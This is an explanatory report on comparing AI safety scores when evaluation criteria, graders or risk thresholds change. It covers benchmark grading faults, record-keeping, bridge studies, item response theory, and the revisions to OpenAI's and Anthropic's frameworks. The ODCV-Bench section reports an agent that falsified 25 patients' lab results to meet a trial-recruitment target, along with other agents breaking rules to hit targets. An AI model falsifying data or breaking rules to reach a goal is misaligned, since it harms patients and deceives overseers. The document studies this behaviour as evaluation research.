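The recorded responses matter most, because even a perfect snapshot of the model cannot be relied on to reproduce them. NAAIMES warns that a model's output varies even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests. The same model may also have different capabilities depending on the provider.

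The last row of the table comes from a case in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, an audit by Yangze Liu. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, publishes full records of AI agents' runs. On the τ-bench airline tasks that involve the database, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the test. But the grading code ran only when an episode formally ended, and the general agent often sent the customer a closing message and stopped without formally ending the episode. Only 51% of its episodes reached the grader, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded those by the same rule, the general agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

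HAL's records also contained actions that the agents never took. The grader checks an episode by replaying the correct actions, and the code wrote these into the same list as the agent's own. Liu found replayed actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the list contained the complete correct sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls. In a safety test, someone re-scoring a record like this could credit an agent with precautions it never took.

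### What developers cannot keep or publish

Some safety tests use real conversations, as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol did. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data and often gives people the right to have it deleted.

Deletions can distort a re-scored figure. Suppose model A's 1,000 prompts came from users, and 40 of the responses were unsafe under v1. If users later ask the developer to delete 50 of the conversations, including 20 with unsafe responses, the rate under v1 falls from 4% to 2.1%, although neither the model nor the criteria changed. The developer should therefore log how many responses it deleted, and compare v1 with v2 only on the 950 that remain. Removing names and other personal details avoids some deletions, but it may also remove a fact on which the label depends, such as the user's age.

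Hazardous content mainly limits what developers can publish. They can keep dangerous responses under tight security, but they can't print them in a system card. ISED advises evaluators not to publish datasets with detailed answers about weapons or cyberattacks, or details that would help people jailbreak a model (get round its safeguards). It also advises withholding a large part of even harmless test sets, because later models may learn the answers from anything public.

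When some details behind a result cannot be published, an independent party can still check them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers give sensitive details to a third party and include its statement in the report. Anthropic has given METR broader access, which *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares to an employee's. It explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity would be a much weaker reason to withhold a rubric, since readers need the rubric to know what a score means.

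A developer that cannot publish its responses can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An evaluator who later gets access to the file can then confirm that the developer has not edited the responses since publishing the hash.

### Two dates for every label

A developer that overwrites an old label destroys evidence about its own release decision. It can avoid this by keeping an append-only record, adding new labels but never changing or removing old ones unless the law requires deletion. Each label needs the date the model gave the response and the date the scorer assigned the label. Database designers call such records bitemporal.

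Take the reply about data breaches from the first section, and suppose that model A gave it. The judge model rated it 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, and in this version of the example v2 lowers the cut-off from 4 to 3. The entry might look like this:

| Response A-0412 | As first reported | As re-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Date of response | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 |
| Date of label | 10 March 2025 | 16 March 2026 |
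| Criteria | v1.0.0 | v2.0.0 |
| Scorer | Judge model J, January 2025 snapshot | Same snapshot, stored rating |
| Rating | 3 | 3 |
| Cut-off for "unsafe" | 4 | 3 |
| Label | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reason | First scoring | Developer adopted a stricter cut-off |

The rating is the same in both columns, so a reader can see that the cut-off alone changed the label. A regulator reviewing A's release in April 2025 would use the latest label assigned by then, which is "safe". A buyer comparing A with B would use the label under v2.

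The entry needs both the date of the response and the date of the label. Without the label's date, the "unsafe" label would appear to come from March 2025, and the developer would seem to have released a model despite a known failure. Without the response's date, a response from 2025 would look like a new failure in 2026.

If the developer later finds a mistake in the entry, it adds a third column instead of editing the second. Anthropic already treats some of its policy documents this way. It keeps earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, with the date each took effect and a copy that marks the changes. Three versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so a label that cited only "the policy" would soon be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former safety goals in their original wording,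 with later updates underneath. When Anthropic corrected a deadline in the roadmap in July 2026, it gave both the right date, 30 September, and the wrong one, 15 September. OpenAI, by contrast, left out the old values when it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores.

### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

The maintainers of τ²-bench call re-scoring "re-grading". Liu re-graded public files from three parts of the test, using four versions of the grading code.

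The maintainers handled the banking tasks best. Before release 1.0.1, which fixed grading errors, they warned that old and new banking scores would not be comparable, and they published the leaderboard's scores from before and after the fix. Liu found no pass that became a fail. Even so, some models gained more than others, so the fix reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

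Release 1.0.0 changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The maintainers listed these changes but did not warn that results might not be comparable across versions. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older files, 77 of the 800 results flipped, some in each direction. No model's score moved by more than 7 points, but GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

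As the first section described, the replay of the telecom tasks lacked the simulated user's tools. τ²-bench has a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer, and the re-grading code recognised this mode by a single agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the code treated them as ordinary runs and left the tools out. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%, without an error message. A file from the agent that the code did recognise kept its original score, which confirms the cause. As of 3 November 2026, the maintainers had not yet approved a volunteer's fix.

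A drop from 99% to 17% would make most people suspicious, but the same fault could go unnoticed in a safety test. Harmful tool calls that fail on replay do no damage, so the agent would look safer than it was.

### Notes beside unchanged numbers

HAL's maintainers responded to Liu's findings by adding notes, without changing the scores, costs or stored records. On 3 September 2026 Liu reported the ungraded episodes, the grader's stray actions and a fault in the cost column, which counted some model calls twice. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The maintainers reproduced all three problems. Their notes, dated 5 October, describe the general agent's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with the other agent's. They also warn that the leaderboard overstates costs by different amounts in different rows.

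Five weeks is a quick response, and the notes are accurate. But sorting the leaderboard by score still gives the old order, and copies of the records downloaded in August don't include the notes. These are errors, so under the rules in the previous section HAL should also publish corrected values beside the old ones once it has checked them.

Liu recommends pinning the evaluator, which means naming the exact grading code and task data behind every score. Whoever re-grades old runs should publish a "diff", a task-by-task list of changes, with the scores before and after. The code should stop, not just issue warnings, if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original. For archives that nobody can edit any more, Liu proposes an errata file inside the download that lists the affected records and explains how to correct them. τ²-bench's maintainers went further with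 release 2.0.0 and put results from versions 1.x and 2.0 on separate tabs, which amounts to a break in series.

Liu's audit also needed a correction. The first version looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, so it missed 73 episodes where those actions appeared in the middle. Liu posted the correction in the same public discussion as the original report, where people who had read the first figures could find it.

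### Major, minor and cosmetic edits

NAAIMES recommends version numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0. Evaluators raise the first number for significant changes to the design, the middle one for additions or adjustments, and the last one for bug fixes. Software developers use the same scheme, but it can mislead when applied to safety scores, because a bug fix can change more labels than a redesign. τ²-bench's release 1.0.1 was numbered as a bug fix, yet it reordered the banking leaderboard.

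For a safety record, the version number should depend on whether an edit can change a stored response's label or what a published total covers:

| Type of edit | Examples | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A new definition of harm, cut-off or scorer; a merged category; a bug fix that changes labels | Re-score them, or mark a break in series |
| Minor | A new category with its own prompts and its own score; a rewording that a relabelling test has shown to be harmless | Keep them, and note which version they used |
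| Cosmetic | Changes to layout, footnotes or names that the scorer never sees | Keep them, and log the edit |

OpenAI's move from 6 to 11 categories of misaligned behaviour would be a major change because it can change the labels of sessions the company has already scored. Adding its emotional reliance test would be a minor change because the test has its own prompts and score. Renaming "violence" as "gore" is cosmetic if the judge model's instructions stay the same. Anthropic logged another cosmetic change in October 2025, when it corrected a first author's name in a footnote to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025). Logging such a small edit is worthwhile because readers can then see that the scores did not change in the same edit.

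Rewording a judge model's instructions is the hardest case, because an edit that looks cosmetic may change the results. In Zhang's experiment, phrasing alone changed one model's harmful rate by up to 20 points. The developer should treat any such edit as major until it has relabelled a sample of stored responses and found no more changed labels than the judge's ordinary inconsistency would produce.

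The sample has to be large. If none of 300 labels changes, a rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share that would change in the full set. For model A, 1% is 10 responses, which is a lot compared with its 40 unsafe ones. The developer can learn more from the same effort by including more borderline responses in the sample, since their labels are the most likely to change.

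A version number shows which results are comparable, not whether a change fixed an error, so the developer should mark corrections of errors separately. The developer should also include the judge model's exact snapshot in the version, because otherwise the provider could update the judge without the version number changing.

These rules will produce many major versions, and a developer that revises its rubric every month would end up with a series of results that can't be compared with each other. It can avoid this by collecting non-urgent edits and introducing them together, perhaps once or twice a year, so that it re-scores the old responses only once per batch. It should still correct errors without waiting for the next revision.

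### What current guidance covers

McCaslin and colleagues' checklist covers much of what a later evaluator would need to re-score results. Developers have to give the exact model version and the number of test items, describe how they created the grading criteria, and identify any model that did the grading. They don't have to say whether the criteria have changed since the last report. If two successive reports follow the checklist, a reader may spot a change by comparing the descriptions, but won't know how much it affected the scores.

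In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues accept that changing a test can improve it, but point out that outsiders cannot follow such changes without good documentation. Their example is ProtocolQA, a published biology test that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model.

ISED's advice is also about describing the current test fully, as is Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users. Anthropic asks for a precise definition of pass and fail, judge models checked against human experts, and enough published material for others to reproduce the results. It doesn't say what to do with old results if the definition of a pass changes.

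Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and wrote a checklist for designers. They want designers to state which risks each benchmark covers and which it leaves out, but found explicit statements of this kind for only 72. If the definition of harm later widens, such a statement lets evaluators tell whether the old score was meant to cover the new harm. Yu and colleagues also suggest that designers accept new attacks from outsiders and add them in numbered versions, which would track changes to the prompts.

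Anthropic's set of recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), begins by pointing out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it did better on a set of tests somebody built. The claim therefore depends on both models facing the same tests under the same criteria.

NAAIMES recommends version numbers and identical criteria for any comparison. It also recommends that evaluators who refine a protocol or rubric document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. IAS 8 requires much the same of a company that changes an accounting policy. However, the NAAIMES advice concerns refinements during testing and does not explain what to do with results already published under an earlier version.

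The document also covers mainly capability tests. It excludes tests of refusals, behavioural tendencies and agents, and these tests make up much of a safety record. But NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also suit agent tests, and its advice on logs and version numbers would work just as well for refusal tests.

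## How can safety be compared across a change of criteria?

A developer that kept the records described in the previous section can usually make a fair comparison by re-scoring the old model's responses under the new criteria. If the responses are missing or too expensive to grade again, it can re-run the old model, estimate the effect of the change from a sample, or link the two scales statistically. These methods require progressively stronger assumptions. If none of them works, the developer should declare a break in series.

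### Re-scoring stored responses

Re-scoring gives the strongest comparison because nothing changes except the criteria. In the first section's example, model A had 90 unsafe responses per 1,000 under criteria v2, and its successor, model B, had 60. The rates differ by 3 percentage points. If the samples are independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about 0.7 to 5.3 points, so B's lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

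Besides a complete record, the method requires old prompts that gave the model a chance to fail in the new way. Suppose v2 adds emotional reliance, but all of v1's prompts were about weapons and fraud. Re-scoring would find almost no emotional reliance in A's responses because none of the prompts were likely to bring it out. The developer would need to run the old model on new prompts.

### Re-running old models

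A re-run requires the same model, which the developer can restore fairly easily if it still has the weights and settings. This is harder for anyone who uses the model through an online service, because the provider may have changed the model or its filters.

BioTIER, a test of how models handle biology questions, shows how large such changes can be. It has 398 hazardous prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put every prompt to 52 models ten times each. Weeks later they repeated the test on four of the models, with identical prompts and grading:

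| Hazardous prompts refused | May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Chance rarely moves averages over ten attempts at 398 prompts by 12 to 28 points. The likely explanation for Gemini's change is that nearly all of its refusals in July came from a filter in Google's service, whereas the model itself wrote all of them in May.

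If a developer had tightened its criteria between May and July and then re-run GPT-5.5 to get a score under the new ones, it could easily have blamed the criteria for a 15-point drop they did not cause. A developer can avoid this mistake by grading the new run under both the old criteria (v1) and the new ones (v2). The difference between those two scores comes from the criteria. Any difference between the new v1 score and the published one comes from chance or from a change in the model, its safeguards or the scorer.

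Outsiders can also check whether a service still runs the model they tested. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected a second set of answers from 16 hosted models on 500 selected prompts and matched each model to the one whose earlier answers agreed most with its new ones. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It can confirm that a model still behaves as before but can't prove that the weights are the same.

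### Bridge studies

Sometimes a developer can apply the new criteria to only some of its old results, perhaps because human experts have to do the grading or because it has deleted its earliest models' responses. It can then run a bridge study, a method health statisticians have used for decades. It scores one sample under both sets of criteria and uses the result to adjust the other old figures.

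Governments classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases, or ICD, which the World Health Organization revises from time to time. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths up to 1998 and ICD-10 from 1999. To measure the effect of the switch, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, and compared the underlying cause of death under both revisions. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

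comparability ratio = deaths from the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths from the same cause under ICD-9

Influenza and pneumonia accounted for 72,371 of the deaths under ICD-9 but 50,526 under ICD-10, a ratio of 0.6982. Most of the difference came from one rule. If a certificate lists pneumonia together with a disease that led to it, ICD-10 more often treats that disease as the underlying cause.

In the official figures, deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, so on a comparable basis the fall was only 0.7%.

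### Why a ratio may not transfer

An AI developer can calculate the same ratio. Of model A's 1,000 responses, 40 were classified as unsafe under v1. Under v2, 30 of those 40 stay unsafe and 60 of the other 960 become unsafe. The v2 total is 90, so the ratio is 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25.

Now suppose the developer has another old model, C, that also had 40 unsafe responses under v1. Multiplying by A's ratio gives an estimate of 90 under v2. But when the developer actually re-scores C's responses, it finds only 50:

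| Responses per 1,000 | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe under v1 | 40 | 40 |
| Still unsafe under v2 | 30 | 30 |
| Newly unsafe under v2 | 60 | 20 |
| Total unsafe under v2 | 90 | 50 |
| Ratio | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Model B had 60 unsafe responses under v2, so the mistaken estimate of 90 for Model C makes C look worse than B, when C is slightly better.

A and C looked the same under v1 because v1 didn't measure the behaviour they differ on. If v2 added emotional reliance, for instance, A might be a warm, flattering model that often encourages it, and C a terse one that rarely does. The 40 responses that v1 flagged contain no information about this difference.

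The ratio would mislead even if v2 affected every model's responses in the same way. For A, v2 kept 75% of the flagged responses and added 6.25% of the unflagged ones. With the same percentages, a model with 100 unsafe responses under v1 would have 75 + 56 = 131 under v2, but the ratio gives 225. A model with only 10 under v1 would have about 69, but the ratio gives 23. The ratio fails because most of A's unsafe responses under v2 were safe under v1, and a model with fewer unsafe responses under v1 has more safe ones that v2 could flag. A developer should therefore publish both percentages as well as the ratio. A's percentages still wouldn't fit model C, whose share of newly flagged responses was only about 2%.

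Mortality ratios can also go out of date. Under ICD-9, coders classified terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, while under ICD-10 any mention of Alzheimer's counts as Alzheimer's disease. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55 in the 1996 sample, but doctors were increasingly using the looser terms. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would be at least 1.69 if based on 1998 deaths, and perhaps as high as 1.8 or 1.9 if based on 1999 deaths. They also advised caution in applying national ratios to a single state, race or age group, since each may have a different mix of causes.

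AI developers should expect a ratio to drift even further than this one did in three years within one country. Two models can differ much more than the deaths of 1996 and 1999 do, particularly if the developer trained one of them to avoid the harm that the new criteria add. A bridge study should therefore include several dissimilar models and report each harm category separately.

### Sampling error and scorer error

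A's ratio of 2.25 is based on few unsafe responses, so its 95% interval is wide, at roughly 1.7 to 3.0. Multiplying another model's count of 40 by this interval gives a range of 68 to 118. C's true count of 50 falls outside that range because the interval accounts only for chance variation in A's sample, not for differences between models. The other model's count of 40 is also subject to chance, so the range for its long-run rate, rather than its count in one test, is wider, at about 60 to 135 per 1,000.

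Ranges given for adjusted figures can easily leave out some of this uncertainty. The Wisconsin health department's *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives an adjusted figure of 379 deaths from septicemia (blood poisoning) in 1998, with a 95% range of 375 to 383. That range covers only the error in the national ratio. Random variation in the number of deaths would add about 40 in either direction.

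Scorers also make mistakes. Suppose v2's scorer misses 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Of its 90 flags for model A, about 72 would be unsafe responses and 18 would be false alarms. It would also have missed about 8 unsafe responses, so the true total would be about 80. If it wrongly flagged 4% of safe responses instead, the true total would be only about 58. A small change in the false-alarm rate has this large an effect because most responses are safe.

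A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't correct for a biased scorer. To correct for bias, the developer needs human labels for some flagged and some unflagged responses. Using several judge models helps to find doubtful cases. BioTIER uses three, which reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they graded. At that rate, a test of 1,000 responses would leave 40 without consensus, as many as v1 flagged for model A.

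### Linking scales statistically

School examiners have a related problem, because they write new questions every year but must keep grades comparable. One solution is to repeat some of last year's questions. If this year's pupils do equally well on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the examiners conclude that the new questions are harder and adjust the marks. This is called test equating with common items.

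Suppose two versions of a safety test share 200 prompts. The old model responds safely to 90% of the shared prompts and 95% of the prompts found only in the old version. The new model also responds safely to 90% of the shared prompts, but to only 85% of the prompts found only in the new version. The equal scores on the shared prompts suggest that the models are about equally safe and the new prompts are harder.

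This reasoning fails if the shared prompts don't resemble the rest of the test, or if the new model saw them in training. In the latter case its 90% is too high, and the evaluator will give it too much credit on the new prompts as well.

Equating also requires that the shared prompts be scored by the same criteria, so it can correct for harder prompts but not for a new definition of harm. If the definition changes, the evaluator has to treat each old prompt as a new item and find models scored under both definitions, which amounts to another bridge study.

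Item response theory, or IRT, extends the idea to large collections of items and test-takers. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model gives a safe response to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, which here means its tendency to respond safely, and b is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability of a safe response is 50%. The prompt's discrimination, a, is how sharply that probability rises as ability increases. If θ is 1 and a is 1, the model responds safely 73% of the time to a prompt of difficulty 0, but only 27% of the time to one of difficulty 2. A computer estimates all these quantities together from a table of results. This can place two models on the same scale even if they answered different prompts, provided the table has enough overlap.

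*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks, treating each as a single item. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 capability benchmarks. No model had taken every test, but many had taken several, and these shared models connected old, easy benchmarks with new, hard ones. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

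Old models are useful as links in such a scale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a similar scale and had results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 17 measures dating from 2024 to 2026. A developer can get the same kind of link by keeping one old model running and giving it every new test.

Ho and colleagues assumed that a single number can describe a model's capability, but acknowledged that this is not strictly true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

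The assumption is much harder to defend for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' estimated abilities. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that look harmful. If the old criteria mostly reward refusals and the new ones also penalise falsehoods, putting both on one scale would produce a number with no clear meaning.

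IRT also needs many test-takers, and few developers have enough old models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item properties well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models and still found that a basic fit was unstable. They split the models in half and picked the 25 prompts from one benchmark, AdvBench, that discriminated best among models in the first half. In the second half, these prompts retained only 28% of that discrimination. Adding statistical constraints raised the figure to 68%.

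### Breaks in series

If the responses and the old model are no longer available, and the two versions of the test have neither prompts nor models in common, no calculation can connect their scores. The developer should then declare a break in series, give its date and the reason for it, and leave a gap in the line on any chart. The developer should also declare a break when the two versions measure different things, even if a statistical link is possible.

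The break need not cover every category. Anderson and colleagues published ratios for more common causes of death but not for those their sample represented poorly, including measles and malaria. A developer could likewise continue its series for fraud and break the one for privacy.

Some comparisons remain possible after a break. If everything unsafe under v1 is still unsafe under v2, A must have at least 40 unsafe responses under v2. A successor with 35 unsafe responses under v2 on the same prompts would then have done better than A, even though A's exact count is unknown. In the example above, v2 also reclassified 10 of A's unsafe responses as safe, so the developer could not make this comparison.

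### Keeping the criteria fixed

Evaluators can avoid these problems by using the same test for several years or by giving old and new models the same test at the same time. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. (This is not the Li who studied judge drift.) Its test, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would pass.

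Each scenario comes in two wordings, which gives 80 runs per model. Four judge models rated the severity of each run from 0 to 5, except that none of them rated its own runs, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. Li and colleagues tested current models from nine product families, along with a predecessor of each from 2025:

| Product family | Violation rate, older model | Violation rate, newer model |
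|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Kimi's rise and Claude Opus's fall each amount to about one run in 80. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling noise, so the evidence that these two families got worse is much stronger than the evidence that more families improved than worsened. A change of criteria cannot explain the two increases, because the scenarios and judging rules were the same for both generations. The judges could still have made mistakes, since no human checked their ratings.

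SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that maintains BioTIER, follows individual models after release instead of comparing generations. It began running the test regularly after the shifts between May and July. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November. Both changes came from the filters around the models. Neither a test with only hazardous prompts nor the scores published at launch would have shown the improvement in Opus 5.5.

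A fixed test cannot detect harms that its designers left out. ODCV-Bench's agents work through a command line and have no lasting relationship with a user, so repeating the benchmark would never reveal emotional reliance.

Fixed tests also become too easy. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). Item response theory could still rank these models, but their ranking depends on the few prompts that some of them fail.

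A third drawback is leakage. Li and colleagues have published their scenarios and code, so a later fall in violations could mean a model had learned the test in training. Withholding some prompts, as ISED advises, reduces this risk, but then outsiders can't inspect them.

A developer can limit these drawbacks by keeping a core of prompts and criteria fixed and adding new tests alongside it. When the core has to change, the developer should run both the old and new versions on the same models for at least one release. The models should include its newest ones, because a bridge study that used only old models could go out of date as quickly as the ratio for Alzheimer's disease did.

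## What happens to past models when a risk threshold is redefined?

If re-scoring raises a model's unsafe rate from 4% to 9%, people may think less of the model, but the new score does not by itself oblige the developer to do anything. Developers do have duties when a model crosses a risk threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and it required stronger measures for a model that crossed a threshold. If a developer moves a threshold, a model already in service may need more or less protection than it has, even though the model hasn't changed.

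Thresholds exist to impose duties. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that thresholds were meant to pressure developers. A company that has publicly called a capability unsafe without certain safeguards has a strong reason to finish them in time.

OpenAI has a similar document called the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, in which the thresholds are called critical capability levels. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

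### OpenAI drops persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place.

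OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (15 April 2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company cut the levels to two, High and Critical, dropping Low and Medium. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of research categories, which also includes long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. OpenAI studies the risks on this list, but they do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

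The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says a risk must meet all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria and removed it from the framework. It now relies on the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He pointed to the old definition of critical persuasion, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability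 level for harmful manipulation that September.

In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. Under the 2025 framework the model has no persuasion rating, and "medium" is no longer a defined level. OpenAI's duties for GPT-4o did not change, because it could already release a model rated medium. But the new framework offers no way to tell whether a later model is more persuasive than GPT-4o was.

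### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and Anthropic rewrote it in version 3.3 of its policy on 26 May 2026. The old wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the new wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

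| CB-2 threshold | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, from design to deployment |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
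| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only the AI models of 2023 |

The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to cross. A model that saves a weapons team months of work helps it significantly but does not replace the specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. In his later commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts replacing experts as the main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

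The change in the third row makes the threshold easier to cross, because a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 now counts. A model could therefore cross either the old or the new threshold without crossing the other.

According to Anthropic's changelog, the revision is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The changelog does not mention that the two parts of the definition moved in opposite directions, or which existing models the change might affect.

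### Mythos 5 under both wordings

On 9 June 2026, two weeks after the revision, Anthropic released a model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts the model below CB-2, but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

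That phrase is close to the old threshold. Mythos 5 gives significant help, and the old wording mentioned moderately resourced teams only as an example, so well-resourced teams count too. It is unclear from the card's summary whether the help extends to weapons far worse than COVID-19, as the old wording required. Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, but Anthropic could have argued otherwise.

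| Test | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help to relevant actors | Met | Not enough |
| Replacement of scarce experts | Not required | Not met, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Scale of damage | Unclear | Lower bar than before |
| Classification of Mythos 5 | Probably above | Below |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a classification of its models under the old wording. Its August 2026 risk report came close, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In it, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help the relevant threat actors and stated that they do not meet the new threshold. Readers who have the old text can compare it with that acknowledgement to infer how the models would have been classified.

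Mythos 5 never had a label under the old wording, so strictly speaking it was not reclassified. Models that did have a label probably kept it. Anthropic had placed them below CB-2 with more confidence, and a model that did not significantly help a weapons team is unlikely to replace the team's leading expert. The revision mattered most for the next model to be assessed.

Redefining the threshold changed the model's label more than its safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds even though it judged that the model had crossed only one. The essay proposes warning levels between the two because developers already make many decisions in that uncertain range.

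For models above CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights roughly to RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing this unilaterally, but its risk reports must discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company meets the matching standard. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security is still at its own third tier, which does not cover attacks by nation states. If Mythos 5 had been above CB-2, Anthropic would have had to explain that gap.

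Anthropic has kept to the new wording since. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also falls short of replacing rare experts.

### A threshold for the pace of research

A technical adjustment can also change which situations count. One way for AI to cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is to double the pace of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the actual pace with the pace it would expect without AI's help. In version 3.4, it also compares the actual pace with the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much.

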